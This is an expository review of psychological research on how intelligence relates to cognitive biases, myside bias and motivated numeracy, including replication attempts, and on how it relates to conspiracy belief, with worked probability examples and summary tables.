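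Stanovich and West (1998), in *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?*, tested over 900 people on problems that require using both the base rate and the false-alarm rate. Those who saw that the false-alarm rate was relevant, and adjusted their estimates correctly for it, scored higher on tests of cognitive ability, but those who thought the base rate was relevant did not. A single score for "base-rate neglect" can therefore hide a real benefit of ability.

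The official answer is sometimes open to doubt. In one of the stereotype problems, Kurt works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits, and he comes from a sample with about 332 people living in farmhouses for every one in a condo. The official answer is that he probably lives in a farmhouse. Burgoyne and colleagues concede that this depends on how strongly the description suggests a condo. If the description fits condo residents 300 times as often as farmhouse residents, the odds that he lives in a condo are 300 to 332, a chance of about 47%. Someone who thought the description slightly stronger evidence than that would be right to say condo, but the test would count the answer as a bias.

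### What the Cognitive Reflection Test adds

If intelligence tests don't measure the habit of noticing when a tempting answer is wrong, a test built around such answers should predict biases better. Maggie Toplak, West and Stanovich examined this in 2011 using the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. The test predicted performance on a wide range of bias tasks better than measures of cognitive ability, executive functions such as self-control, or self-reported thinking style. It still added substantially to the prediction after they statistically controlled for all of these. They concluded that the test captures a tendency to settle for easy answers, which intelligence tests don't assess.

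Part of this success is unsurprising because the bat-and-ball problem is close to being a bias task itself. It has a tempting wrong answer, so performance on it should predict performance on other puzzles that have one.

Skill at arithmetic is a more serious rival explanation. *Cognitive Reflection Versus Calculation in Decision Making* separates resisting the intuitive answer from calculating the right one, which the test mixes together. Someone who says that the ball costs 10 pence has accepted the intuitive answer, while someone who says 7 pence has resisted it but got the sum wrong. Across two studies, numerical skill accounted for the test's ability to predict better decisions and financial outcomes, and the tendency to resist the intuitive answer added no predictive power. By this account, high scorers do well mainly because they are good with numbers, which is closer to knowing the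 rule than to noticing that it applies.

Some versions of the test need no arithmetic. In *The Structure of Cognitive Abilities Related to (Ir)Rationality*, Sobkow, Olszewska and Sirota (2021) found that numerical skill, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and reflection, as measured by one of these verbal versions, were best treated as three separate abilities. All three were related to a general measure of irrationality that included belief bias, denominator neglect and superstition. The reflection test therefore probably measures more than arithmetic. But the three abilities were also correlated, so the study doesn't show that reflection has an effect of its own.

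### Whether rationality is separate from intelligence

Stanovich and West hold that intelligence tests largely fail to measure rationality. Others suspect that rationality tests mostly measure intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues compared intelligence and rationality using latent variables, which are statistical estimates of what several tests have in common. Random errors on one test don't carry over to the next, so the tests' unreliability has little effect on the correlation between two latent variables.

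In one study, people took ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality. The researchers then excluded the skin-cancer type of problem because its results went in the opposite direction from what was expected. A factor common to the other three rationality tests accounted for 74% of the variance in the conjunction test, 33% in the stereotype test and 11% in the four-card task. "Rationality" in this study therefore mainly means handling probabilities in stories about people.

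This variable correlated with general intelligence at 0.54, so the two share about 29% of their variance. A model that treated them as the same thing fitted the data clearly worse. The three tests still shared some variance after Burgoyne and colleagues removed the part due to general intelligence. They conclude that rationality and intelligence are related but distinct. They also acknowledge that the tests may correlate partly because their questions look alike. Two of the three ask people to choose between a probability and a stereotype.

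The study gives some support to the idea that ability helps people hold back a tempting answer. Some of the tests measured attention control, for example by having people look away from a flashing asterisk to spot a letter on the other side of the screen. Rationality and fluid intelligence correlated at 0.56, which fell to 0.32 after allowing for attention control. However, Burgoyne and colleagues could separate attention control from fluid intelligence only after dropping one of the attention tests. With that test included, the two correlated at 0.93.

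Timothy Bates reached a different conclusion by studying twins who took an intelligence test and a test of "cognitive rationality", the tendency to approach problems carefully instead of leaping to conclusions. *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability* compares three statistical models, one of which treats the two traits as separate. Bates found that both traits were heritable, and that rationality was a good measure of general intelligence rather than a distinct ability. Dolan (2025) writes in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* that illogical choices might be another sign of lower intelligence.

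Bates's result counts against the view that careful problem-solving is a talent separate from intelligence. It has much less bearing on anchoring, or on framing when each person sees only one version of the question, since even careful people may not notice a reason to take care.

Biases also don't correlate strongly enough to suggest one underlying trait. The four rationality tests in Burgoyne and colleagues' study had an average correlation of only 0.24, ignoring the reversed direction of one test. *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks* (Erceg, Galić and Bubić, 2021) reports a weak common factor across several well-known tasks. Most of this factor was explained by numerical skill and actively open-minded thinking, which is a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view. The factor had little or no relationship with how people's lives turned out. But Burgoyne and colleagues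 cite earlier research in which people who did worse on decision-making tests had more trouble in life, even after researchers controlled for fluid intelligence.

Broad tests of rationality correlate with intelligence much more strongly than single biases do. Stanovich's own 20-part test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, correlated at about 0.70 with a short test of cognitive ability, which seems hard to square with his emphasis on how far apart the two are. But a total score averages out whatever is peculiar to each task. If 20 tasks each correlated at 0.25 with intelligence and at 0.20 with one another, their total would correlate with intelligence at

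$$\frac{20\times 0.25}{\sqrt{20+20\times 19\times 0.20}}\approx 0.51$$

Someone's total score can therefore predict their intelligence fairly well, even though intelligence only weakly predicts whether they will make a particular error.

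## Whether intelligence strengthens the defence of existing beliefs

Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate or produce evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Intelligence might help people avoid the many reasoning errors that come from too little thought. Myside bias could be different, because a skilled arguer can find more to say for any position, including a false one.

Psychologists have made three claims about intelligence and bias. The most modest, that intelligence does not reduce myside bias, has held up fairly well. A much stronger claim is that intelligence increases myside bias, so that the most intelligent people on each side of a dispute end up furthest apart. This claim is well known largely because of one experiment, whose result other researchers have mostly failed to replicate. Some psychologists also suspect that intelligence makes people blind to their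 own biases, whether or not it changes the biases themselves.

### Arguing for one's own side

In the 1980s, David Perkins asked people to list arguments about an issue. More intelligent people listed more arguments in total, but intelligence was much less strongly related to how many they listed against their own position. Toplak and Stanovich later asked students for arguments on both sides of questions such as whether students should pay the full cost of their university education. Most gave more arguments for their own view, and the size of the imbalance was unrelated to cognitive ability.

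Paul Klaczynski gave people flawed experiments to criticise, some with welcome conclusions and some with unwelcome ones. People with greater verbal ability wrote better criticisms of both kinds of experiment, but they were still harsher on the unwelcome ones, to about the same degree as everyone else.

Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed this research in 2013, including a study in which Stanovich and West had split a very large group of students by cognitive ability. The study covered 15 issues on which people's beliefs tended to suit their own habits or loyalties. Smokers, for example, were less likely to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and people who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer. The bias was not smaller in the higher-ability group on any of the 15 issues.

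Another of their experiments concerned a car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. When the car was German and the United States was considering a ban, 78% of students supported the ban, compared with 51% when the car was a Ford Explorer and Germany was considering the ban. Students above and below the median in ability showed the same gap. Some of the gap may not be bias, because the two versions also differ in whose lives are at risk, and American students might reasonably feel more entitled to an opinion about American roads.

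Ability does help when someone tells people to set their beliefs aside, as a judge tells jurors to do. One example is the argument that all things smoked are good for the health, cigarettes are smoked, and cigarettes are therefore good for the health. The conclusion follows from the premises, and more able people are more likely to see this when told to assume the premises are true. The tasks on which ability makes no difference contain no such instruction, and newspaper readers don't get one either. This pattern fits Stanovich and West's account of when intelligence helps.

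Most of these studies used students, whose narrow range of ability can weaken correlations. But several of the correlations were zero, and correcting for the narrow range would not change those.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested two explanations of why people disagree about facts that science can settle. One is that people don't understand the evidence, in which case those who are good with numbers should disagree less. The other is that people interpret evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their own group. People who are good with numbers would then be better at interpreting it that way, so they should disagree more.

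The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using it. Each person then saw the results of one invented study. In one version, the study was a trial of a cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

People had to say whether those who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than those who didn't. Most people take one of two shortcuts. They notice that 223 is more than 75, or that 223 is more than 107, and conclude that the cream works. But the groups differ in size, so the right comparison is between proportions:

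$$\frac{223}{223+75}\approx 75\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{107}{107+21}\approx 84\%$$

People did better without the cream. In a second version, the researchers swapped the column headings so that the same numbers showed that the cream worked. The other two versions also used these numbers, but the rows were cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had gone up or down.

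Most people (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, more numerate people did better whatever their politics, but only 48% of the more numerate half were right, compared with 75% of the most numerate tenth. In the gun ban version, the figure for the most numerate tenth fell to 57%.

Numeracy helped people interpret the gun-ban data correctly mainly when the correct answer fit their political views. The table compares people who answered seven numeracy questions correctly with people who answered three, using the statistical model that Kahan and colleagues fitted to the data.

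| Person's politics | What the numbers show about the ban | Gain in accuracy from higher numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | Crime fell (welcome) | 32 points (± 20) |
| Conservative Republican | Crime rose (welcome) | 21 points (± 16) |
| Liberal Democrat | Crime rose (unwelcome) | 11 points (± 20) |
| Conservative Republican | Crime fell (unwelcome) | 3 points (± 16) |

Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to read the numbers correctly when the numbers supported their side than when they contradicted it. Among more numerate people, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues called this effect motivated numeracy.

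Kahan and colleagues explain this by suggesting that everyone starts with a shortcut. People stop there if they like the answer, so the numerate are as wrong as anyone else. Otherwise they look for a mistake, which only the numerate are likely to find. Kahan and colleagues don't regard this as stupid, because one voter's opinion of gun control has no effect on crime, but disagreeing with the group could lose that voter friends. The voter is therefore better off reading the evidence as the group does. If they are right, teaching people more science won't end such disputes.

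The gap widened because more numerate people interpreted welcome results correctly more often than others did, and did no worse with unwelcome ones. Averaged over both gun tables, higher numeracy raised accuracy by about 21 points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. So even this experiment doesn't show that ability makes people worse at reading political data overall.

The estimate is also imprecise. The difference between the gaps of 45 and 25 points is 20 points, give or take 16, so the true difference could be as small as 4. About 110 people scored seven or more on the numeracy test, and they were split across four tables and two political sides, leaving roughly 14 in each group. Fitting the model to everyone's answers helps, but it can't make up for having so few highly numerate people.

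### Attempts to repeat the result

In 2017, Ballarini and Sloman reported failing to replicate motivated numeracy while testing a way to reduce bias. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017), the research group associated with Kahan, published a guest post on how to evaluate this claim, which questioned whether the study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued that failed replications might come from small samples that didn't represent ordinary Americans.

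Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand designed the replication in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023) to meet that objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after checking with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. They kept the original numbers but used five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

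People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped about as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones (regression coefficients of 0.110 and 0.111). On gun control, the original topic, the political gap was 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it, the reverse of the original pattern. With fewer than 500 people per topic, this reversal could easily be chance. Only taxation showed something like the original pattern, and that could be chance too.

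Persson and colleagues had already run a larger test, with about 3,000 people, in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). They published their plan in advance, which is what "preregistered" means, so that they couldn't choose whichever analysis happened to work. They found no general tendency for numeracy to magnify the effect of politics. Stagnaro and colleagues call this result mixed, while *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, which shares three authors with the replication, seems to count it as a failed replication.

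Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave the skin-cream and gun problems to 1,000 Americans recruited online. Numeracy again did not magnify the effect of political identity.

| Study | People | Larger political gap among the numerate? |
|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 | Yes, 45 points against 25 |
| *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* | About 3,000 | No general pattern |
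| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 | No |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 | No |

Among earlier independent replication attempts, Stagnaro and colleagues count one success (an Australian study of climate change), six failures and three mixed results. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical paper on how to interpret the effect, describes the science as "hardly settled". That description is fair across the whole range of topics and countries, but the large American samples leave little reason to expect the effect in general.

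They also don't show that numeracy removes political bias. Stagnaro and colleagues found that politics shifted people's answers by a similar amount at every level of numeracy. Stanovich and West had found the same pattern with cognitive ability and myside bias. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that more numerate people judged the evidence less lopsidedly overall, but that numeracy had no clear effect on how far their judgements leaned toward their own attitudes.

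How researchers present the numbers may matter more than who reads them. Yu and Opfer showed some people the same figures on number lines, where each group's results fill a line of the same length, so the proportions are easy to see. Accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, on both political and non-political problems.

### How unbiased people can disagree

Surveys are the other main source of evidence that ability strengthens partisanship. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans often disagree more about factual questions when they know more science, have more education or score higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) lists examples including the causes of climate change, the risks of fracking and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003.

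Such a pattern could arise without any extra bias. Suppose two people start undecided about a claim, and each reads articles from only one side. Each article multiplies the reader's odds on its conclusion by 1.5. After two articles each, one reader thinks the claim is 69% likely to be true and the other 31%. After ten each, the figures are 98% and 2%. If more able people read more about politics, they will drift further apart even if they process each article in the same way as everyone else. Their mistake would be in choosing what to read, or in trusting a one-sided selection too much, rather than in distorting the evidence in front of them.

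In a 2013 study, Kahan gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test and told them that it measured open-mindedness. He told one group that people who accept climate change score higher, and another that sceptics do. People on the left rated the test as more valid when told that those who accept climate change score higher, and people on the right when told that sceptics do. The difference was largest among those who had scored highest themselves.

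This pattern could come from able people defending their political side, but it could also come from reasonable doubt about results that conflict with their earlier beliefs. Tappin and colleagues point out that political identity goes together with specific beliefs formed earlier, which they call prior beliefs, so changing a result so that it offends someone's politics also makes it conflict with what they already thought was true. It is often reasonable to doubt a source that conflicts with what one has good grounds to believe, such as a thermometer that shows 40°C in a snowstorm.

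Two people can come to disagree about whether a test is sound even if neither wants a particular answer. For example, Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that people who accept climate change are more open-minded than people who don't, and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. Both start out thinking there is an even chance that a test of open-mindedness is sound. A sound test would identify the more open-minded group 90% of the time, and an unsound one would do no better than a coin toss. They then learn that people who accept climate change score higher on the test. By the rules of probability, Ann should now think there is a 60% chance that the test is sound, and Bob should think there is a 34% chance.

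If Ann and Bob had started at 95% and 5%, their verdicts on the test would be 63% and 22%, a gap of 41 points. So if more able partisans start with firmer beliefs, as the surveys suggest, they will disagree more about the quality of new evidence. To an experimenter who measured only their politics, this would look like motivated reasoning that grows with ability.

Ann and Bob still learn from the result, which raises Ann's belief from 80% to 90% and Bob's from 20% to 37%. How someone rates evidence can therefore be a poor guide to how it changes their beliefs. Ziva Kunda found a real example of this in 1987, when she showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical of the research than other people, but they still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

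This explanation fits the skin-cream and gun problems less well, because answering them requires only working out what a set of numbers shows. Someone's beliefs about gun control have no bearing on whether 75% is less than 84%. But prior beliefs could still affect how carefully people check the numbers. A shopper will go through her bill line by line if it is ten times what she expected, but not if it is about right. This is a sensible use of effort and has nothing to do with her identity.

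The original experiment contains a hint of this. The average person was 26 percentage points more likely to get the gun problem right when the numbers showed that crime had risen after a ban. Kahan and colleagues hadn't predicted this, and they suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected a ban not to work.

Yu and Opfer tested the idea by asking people beforehand what effect they expected a gun ban or a skin cream to have. Political outlook correlated only weakly with beliefs about gun bans (0.24). When they used these expectations in place of political identity, motivated numeracy reappeared. Numeracy helped more when the numbers matched what people expected, even for skin cream, which is not a political topic.

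I would be wrong to lean hard on that result, however.

The result came from an analysis that Yu and Opfer hadn't planned. On the skin-cream problem, people were right 61% of the time when the numbers contradicted their expectations and only 37% of the time when the numbers agreed with them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people were protecting a belief.

### Separating beliefs from motives

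To tell motivated reasoning from the reasonable use of prior beliefs, a researcher has to know what each person believed beforehand and what an unbiased person with that belief would conclude. Tappin and colleagues designed an experiment to make this comparison. About 500 Americans rated how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true, with eight statements favouring each party. After each rating, they saw the word "true" or "false", which they knew was right two times in three. Later they rated the statements again.

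Bayes' rule gives the rating that an unbiased person should reach. If *T* means that the statement is true and *S* is the signal, then

$$P(T\mid S)=\frac{P(T)\,P(S\mid T)}{P(T)\,P(S\mid T)+P(\text{not }T)\,P(S\mid\text{not }T)}$$

Someone who starts at 30% and sees "true" should move to

$$\frac{0.3\times\frac{2}{3}}{0.3\times\frac{2}{3}+0.7\times\frac{1}{3}}\approx 46\%$$

She has given the signal too little weight if the statement is unwelcome and she moves only to 35%, and too much if it is welcome and she moves to 70%.

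People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended up closer to the correct figure, though this was clear on only one of two measures of distance. Low scorers changed their estimates too little after welcome signals and too much after unwelcome ones. High scorers changed theirs more after welcome signals and less after unwelcome ones, which mostly reflected greater accuracy. Without the correct figure for comparison, this difference would have looked like stronger political bias. A second study, which measured how informative people thought the signals were, also gave little sign that analytic thinking magnifies political bias.

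The design is precise because it leaves out most of what people argue about in politics. A clever partisan has few grounds for rejecting a signal that is right two times in three, since it has no author to distrust or method to criticise. People also had to remember the signals, which may have given high scorers an advantage unrelated to politics.

A better test might give people a motive without giving them a prior belief. Researchers could invent a policy, tell people at random that their party supports or opposes it, and then show them a table of results. For people who trust the party, its support is some evidence about the policy, so the researchers would have to measure beliefs after the announcement and before the table. If numerate people with the same beliefs at that point still read the table differently according to their party's position, prior beliefs about the policy couldn't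 explain the difference.

Stagnaro and colleagues measured both political identity and prior beliefs. People were 6 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer matched their prior beliefs, and the effect of political identity remained at 8 points. Prior beliefs therefore don't seem to account for all of the partisan bias. Neither effect was larger among more numerate people.

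### Judging political news

Headlines are closer to what people read in everyday life than tables of invented data. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (2024), Mubashir Sultan and colleagues combined the raw data from 31 experiments, in which 11,561 Americans made 256,337 judgements about whether headlines were true. Participants correctly judged 69% of true headlines and 67% of false ones.

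People who scored higher on analytic thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and also readier to call a headline false. But they showed a larger partisan slant, meaning that whether a headline suited their politics had more effect on their willingness to accept it. These findings are compatible, as some invented figures show:

| Headlines accepted as true | Less analytic person | More analytic person |
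|---|---|---|
| True, suits own party | 70% | 85% |
| True, suits other party | 65% | 75% |
| False, suits own party | 45% | 25% |
| False, suits other party | 40% | 15% |

If all four kinds are equally common, the more analytic person is right 80% of the time and the less analytic person about 63%. Yet the more analytic person's slant is 10 points, twice the other's. Someone who wants fewer people to believe false news should welcome more analytic thinking, even if it brings a little more partisanship.

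The larger slant is some of the better evidence that ability strengthens bias, because it comes from so many judgements, but it has the same weakness as the earlier experiments. A headline that favours a person's party usually also fits what that person already believes about politics, and more analytic people may simply rely more on what they know when judging whether a headline is plausible.

### The bias blind spot

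People tend to think they are less prone to biases than others are, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich described several classic biases to people and asked how likely they and others were to commit them. Greater cognitive ability didn't reduce the blind spot for any of the biases. If anything, more able people had a slightly larger one.

A more able person who claims to be less biased than average may be right, because some biases decline with ability. Suppose that the average person makes a certain error 60% of the time, and that a more able person makes it 50% of the time but puts her own rate at 40%. She claims a 20-point advantage but has a 10-point one. A less able person who makes the error 70% of the time and also claims 40% is much more mistaken, although both would get the same blind-spot score. A fair measure of the blind spot has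 to compare people's ratings of themselves with their performance.

West and colleagues tested performance and found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. The people who claimed to be less biased than others were therefore probably not just describing themselves accurately. The finding also means that admitting to bias does little to protect against it.

In 2015, Irene Scopelliti and colleagues developed a longer questionnaire to measure the blind spot and found that it measured something distinct from intelligence. Together, the two studies suggest that clever people are about as blind to their own biases as everyone else, and only weakly support the idea that cleverness makes the blindness worse. Scopelliti's team also found that people with a larger blind spot were more likely to ignore other people's advice, even though advice is one of the few ways to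 learn about a bias one can't see.

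## Whether intelligent people are more or less prone to conspiracy beliefs

Psychologists have mostly found that more intelligent people believe conspiracy theories slightly less than others do. The difference seems to come mainly from the least plausible theories, and it is unclear how much of it intelligence itself causes. Many conspiracy theories rest on claims that don't survive much checking, so people who are good at checking claims ought to reject them. But a skilled arguer can defend a conspiracy theory against almost any objection, for example by claiming that the plotters destroyed the missing evidence or paid the experts who disagree.

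### Resisting a theory and defending it

One hypothesis is that more intelligent people are better at spotting weak claims. Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2024), in *Reasons to Believe*, suggest that people form beliefs in less reliable ways when a question demands more reasoning than they can manage, and that they then find conspiracy theories especially hard to resist. If so, more intelligent people should believe fewer conspiracy theories, and the difference should be largest for the theories with the worst evidence.

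The rival hypothesis is that more intelligent people are better at rationalising their beliefs. If so, they should be just as prone to conspiracy beliefs as other people, or more prone if they have a motive to believe, and the most intelligent believers should be the hardest to persuade otherwise. Ståhl and van Prooijen (2017), in *Epistemic Rationality*, cited the motivated numeracy experiment as a reason to take this hypothesis seriously, though later studies mostly failed to replicate the experiment's result.

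Intelligence could make people both less likely to take up a conspiracy theory and less likely to drop one. Suppose that each year 2% of non-believers take up a theory and 8% of believers drop it. The share of believers settles at 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. If more able people are half as likely to take up the theory but, because they defend it well, also half as likely to drop it, their share settles at 1/(1 + 4), which is also 20%. A survey would find no correlation between ability and belief, even though ability had two large effects. Surveys of who believes therefore can't answer the question without evidence about who changes their mind.

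### What the pooled studies found

Stasielowicz (2022) combined 686 correlations from 127 independent samples, covering 12 traits. Biddlestone and colleagues give the average correlation between cognitive ability and conspiracy beliefs as −0.13. *Conspiracy Theories and Extremism*, a meta-analysis by Bettina Rottweiler and Paul Gill for CREST, a British centre that studies security threats, gives the same figure. Bowes, Costello and Tasimi found a slightly stronger link in *The Conspiratorial Mind* (2023). Yelbuz, Madan and Alper looked at reflective thinking, combining studies that used the Cognitive Reflection Test and similar tasks with studies that asked people about their thinking style.

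| Meta-analysis | What it compared with conspiracy belief | Evidence | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stasielowicz | Cognitive ability | 127 samples for all 12 traits | −0.13 |
| CREST | Cognitive ability | not stated | −0.13 |
| Bowes and colleagues | Intelligence | 26 samples, 12,276 people | −0.16 |
| Bowes and colleagues | Cognitive reflection | 27 samples, 16,387 people | −0.17 |
| Yelbuz, Madan and Alper | Reflective thinking | 145 samples | −0.19 |

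These analyses cover much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. Still, the direction of the correlation is hard to doubt. In Yelbuz, Madan and Alper's analysis, 94% of the estimates were negative, and the 95% confidence interval for the average ran from −0.21 to −0.17. They had 181 correlations available, and when a study reported several of the same kind, they used the weakest in their main analysis.

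Meta-analyses can exaggerate an effect if researchers publish only their striking results. Small studies would then show unusually strong correlations, because only a strong correlation looks convincing in a small study. Yelbuz, Madan and Alper instead found weaker correlations in the small studies. The 23 unpublished studies they included gave much the same results as the published ones. Stasielowicz found no strong evidence of publication bias either, according to the abstract that Ernst (2024) quotes on his blog.

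The strength of the link varies between studies by more than chance would produce. Bowes and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between intelligence and conspiracy belief has a standard deviation of 0.10 across settings. If these correlations are normally distributed, 95% of them lie between about −0.36 and 0.04. In a few settings, then, more intelligent people may be just as prone to conspiracy beliefs as others, or even slightly more prone.

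### How much the difference matters

A correlation of −0.16 means that intelligence accounts for less than 3% of the variance in conspiracy belief. About 45% of people with above-average intelligence would still believe in conspiracies more than the average person does. Conspiracy beliefs are therefore a poor guide to a person's intelligence.

The difference is larger among strong believers. If both traits are normally distributed, about 13% of people with an IQ of 85 would be among the most conspiratorial 10% of the population, compared with 7% of people with an IQ of 115. A health service worried about vaccine refusal might care about that difference, even though most people at both IQ levels are outside the group.

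Unreliable measurement also weakens the observed correlation. Ståhl and van Prooijen's reflection test had a reliability of 0.77, and their list of conspiracy theories had a reliability of 0.87. Correcting for reliabilities like these would strengthen a correlation of −0.19 to about −0.23, which is still modest.

Several attitudes predict conspiracy belief much better than cognitive ability does. In Bowes and colleagues' analysis, conspiracy belief correlated at 0.39 with the belief that the world is dangerous, 0.31 with cynicism and −0.26 with trust. Part of this difference may arise because the attitude and conspiracy questionnaires overlap in content. Someone who agrees that secret groups control world events has almost said that the world is dangerous, whereas a puzzle about shapes has no such overlap.

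Low cognitive ability predicts conspiracy belief somewhat better than ordinary personality traits do. CREST reports correlations of −0.04 for openness, 0.06 for neuroticism and −0.11 for conscientiousness. Biddlestone and colleagues combined 279 studies of the motives for conspiracy belief, such as wanting certainty, security or a good image of one's own group, and found average correlations of 0.14 to 0.16 for the three main kinds. Low ability is therefore about as good a predictor as a typical frustrated motive. No single trait comes close to explaining why people believe conspiracy theories.

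### Plausible and implausible theories

Most research asks people about conspiracy theories that are almost certainly false. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024) point out in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* that this makes it hard to interpret the usual finding that less able people are more likely to believe them. Less able people may be readier to accept implausible statements of any kind, whether or not they involve a conspiracy.

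Some suspicions also turn out to be right, as with Watergate. American activists in the 1960s suspected that the government was infiltrating their movements, and files stolen from an FBI office later proved it.

Imhoff, Frenken and Reusch ran two experiments that separated conspiracy from implausibility. In the first, they invented a set of theories, asked one group of people how plausible each seemed, and gave a second group the three most plausible and the three least plausible. People who did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test, or who found more meaning in empty sentences that sounded impressive, were more likely to believe the implausible theories. Neither measure predicted belief in the plausible ones.

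Invented theories differ in more than plausibility, so the second experiment kept the theory the same and changed the evidence. People read about an event and several explanations for it, including a conspiracy. Over three rounds, they saw new evidence for either the conspiracy or another explanation. People who thought of themselves as less rational, or who were more impressed by empty sentences, were more likely to keep believing in the conspiracy when the evidence supported another explanation. These traits again made no difference when the evidence supported the conspiracy.

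According to *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* (Karlsson, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026), Hattersley and colleagues also found that reflection was associated with disbelief only for theories that people in a pilot study had judged implausible. These results are much more consistent with ability helping people recognise weak claims than with intelligent people disliking conspiracy theories in general. But the first explanation fits imperfectly, because people who follow evidence well should also have been more willing to accept the conspiracy when the evidence supported it, and they weren't. Perhaps nearly everyone followed the evidence in that case, which would leave little variation for ability to explain.

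Researchers sometimes try to avoid the problem by using general statements about secret power instead of specific theories. This helps less than Imhoff and Bertlich had hoped. In the German experiments, general suspicion was still related to reflection, though more weakly than belief in implausible theories was. Imhoff and Bertlich suggest that the general statements are mostly wrong about a country like Germany, and predict that the link with ability should weaken or reverse in very corrupt countries, where suspicion is often justified.

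Yelbuz, Madan and Alper tested whether the correlation between reflection and conspiracy belief depended on how corrupt a country was, and found no sign that it did. However, their test covered specific theories as well as general suspicion, and living in a corrupt country doesn't make it more reasonable to believe that the moon landing was fake. A fairer test would compare countries on general suspicion alone.

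### Performance and self-image

People's descriptions of their own minds predict conspiracy belief less well than tests do. Bowes and colleagues found a correlation of −0.22 for general intelligence tests and −0.21 for tests of verbal reasoning, but only −0.06 when people estimated their own intelligence. For reflective thinking, the advantage of testing depends on what kind of conspiracy belief the study measures:

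| Measure of reflective thinking | Belief in specific theories | General conspiracy belief |
|---|---|---|
| Problems to solve | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Questions about one's own thinking | −0.15 | −0.17 |

The figures come from Yelbuz, Madan and Alper. They make sense if rejecting a specific theory depends on finding its faults, while general suspicion depends more on outlook. The gap for general belief is too small to be meaningful.

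Karlsson and colleagues found a more striking mismatch between measured and self-rated reasoning among 430 Swedes. They sorted people into four groups by their answers to a conspiracy belief questionnaire and gave everyone four reflection problems. The strongest believers solved 2.39 on average and the strongest disbelievers 2.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the strongest believers rated their ability to think logically at 3.99 out of 5, the highest of any group. They also trusted their intuition more than the disbelievers did.

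Karlsson and colleagues suggest that conspiracy beliefs may begin as intuitions, which people then use analytical thinking to justify. The test scores don't support a special role for ability in this, since believers did no better on the problems than anyone else. They differed from others in being more confident in their own logic.

The lack of a difference in test scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group of strongest believers had only 37 people. The gap of 0.2 problems therefore has a margin of error of nearly half a problem either way. An average correlation of −0.19 would imply a gap of roughly 0.8 problems, and one of −0.13 a gap of about 0.5. The study suggests a weaker link than usual, but it can't rule out a link.

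The sample was also unusual. Half of it came from high schools, and the adults came from social media groups, some of which the researchers chose because their members were interested in subjects such as alternative medicine and opposition to vaccines. Two thirds of the adults had a degree. Believers who join a discussion group and then volunteer for a long questionnaire are probably more studious than most believers, which would shrink any difference in reflection between believers and non-believers.

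### People who care about evidence

Reasoning ability may protect people from conspiracy beliefs only if they want to use it. Ståhl and van Prooijen gave 343 Americans seven reflection problems, then asked how important it was to them to base their beliefs on logic and evidence, and how strongly they believed nine well-known conspiracy theories, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among people who valued evidence highly, each additional standard deviation in reflection went with a 0.57-point drop in belief. Among those who didn't, the drop was 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

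This result is attractive because it would explain why clever people sometimes believe strange things. *Critical Thinking, Intelligence, and Unsubstantiated Beliefs* (Bensley, 2023) gives the example of Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes. Doyle had trained as a doctor, and he wrote sceptically about a new theory of tuberculosis even though his wife had the disease. Yet he believed that a medium had put him in touch with his dead son, despite warnings from the magician Harry Houdini that mediums used tricks.

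The experimental evidence is less reliable than the anecdote. Ståhl and van Prooijen's second study repeated the pattern for paranormal belief but not for conspiracy belief, so the first study may have found the latter by chance. The second study also suggested that general cognitive ability mattered rather than a reflective style.

Even in the first study, people who valued evidence more were also more suspicious in general, agreeing more often that seemingly unconnected events result from secret activities. Suspicion was highest among those who valued evidence but did badly on the reflection problems. Ståhl and van Prooijen suggest that such people want the truth but lack the skill to find it, and if that is right, telling them to think for themselves would presumably not help.

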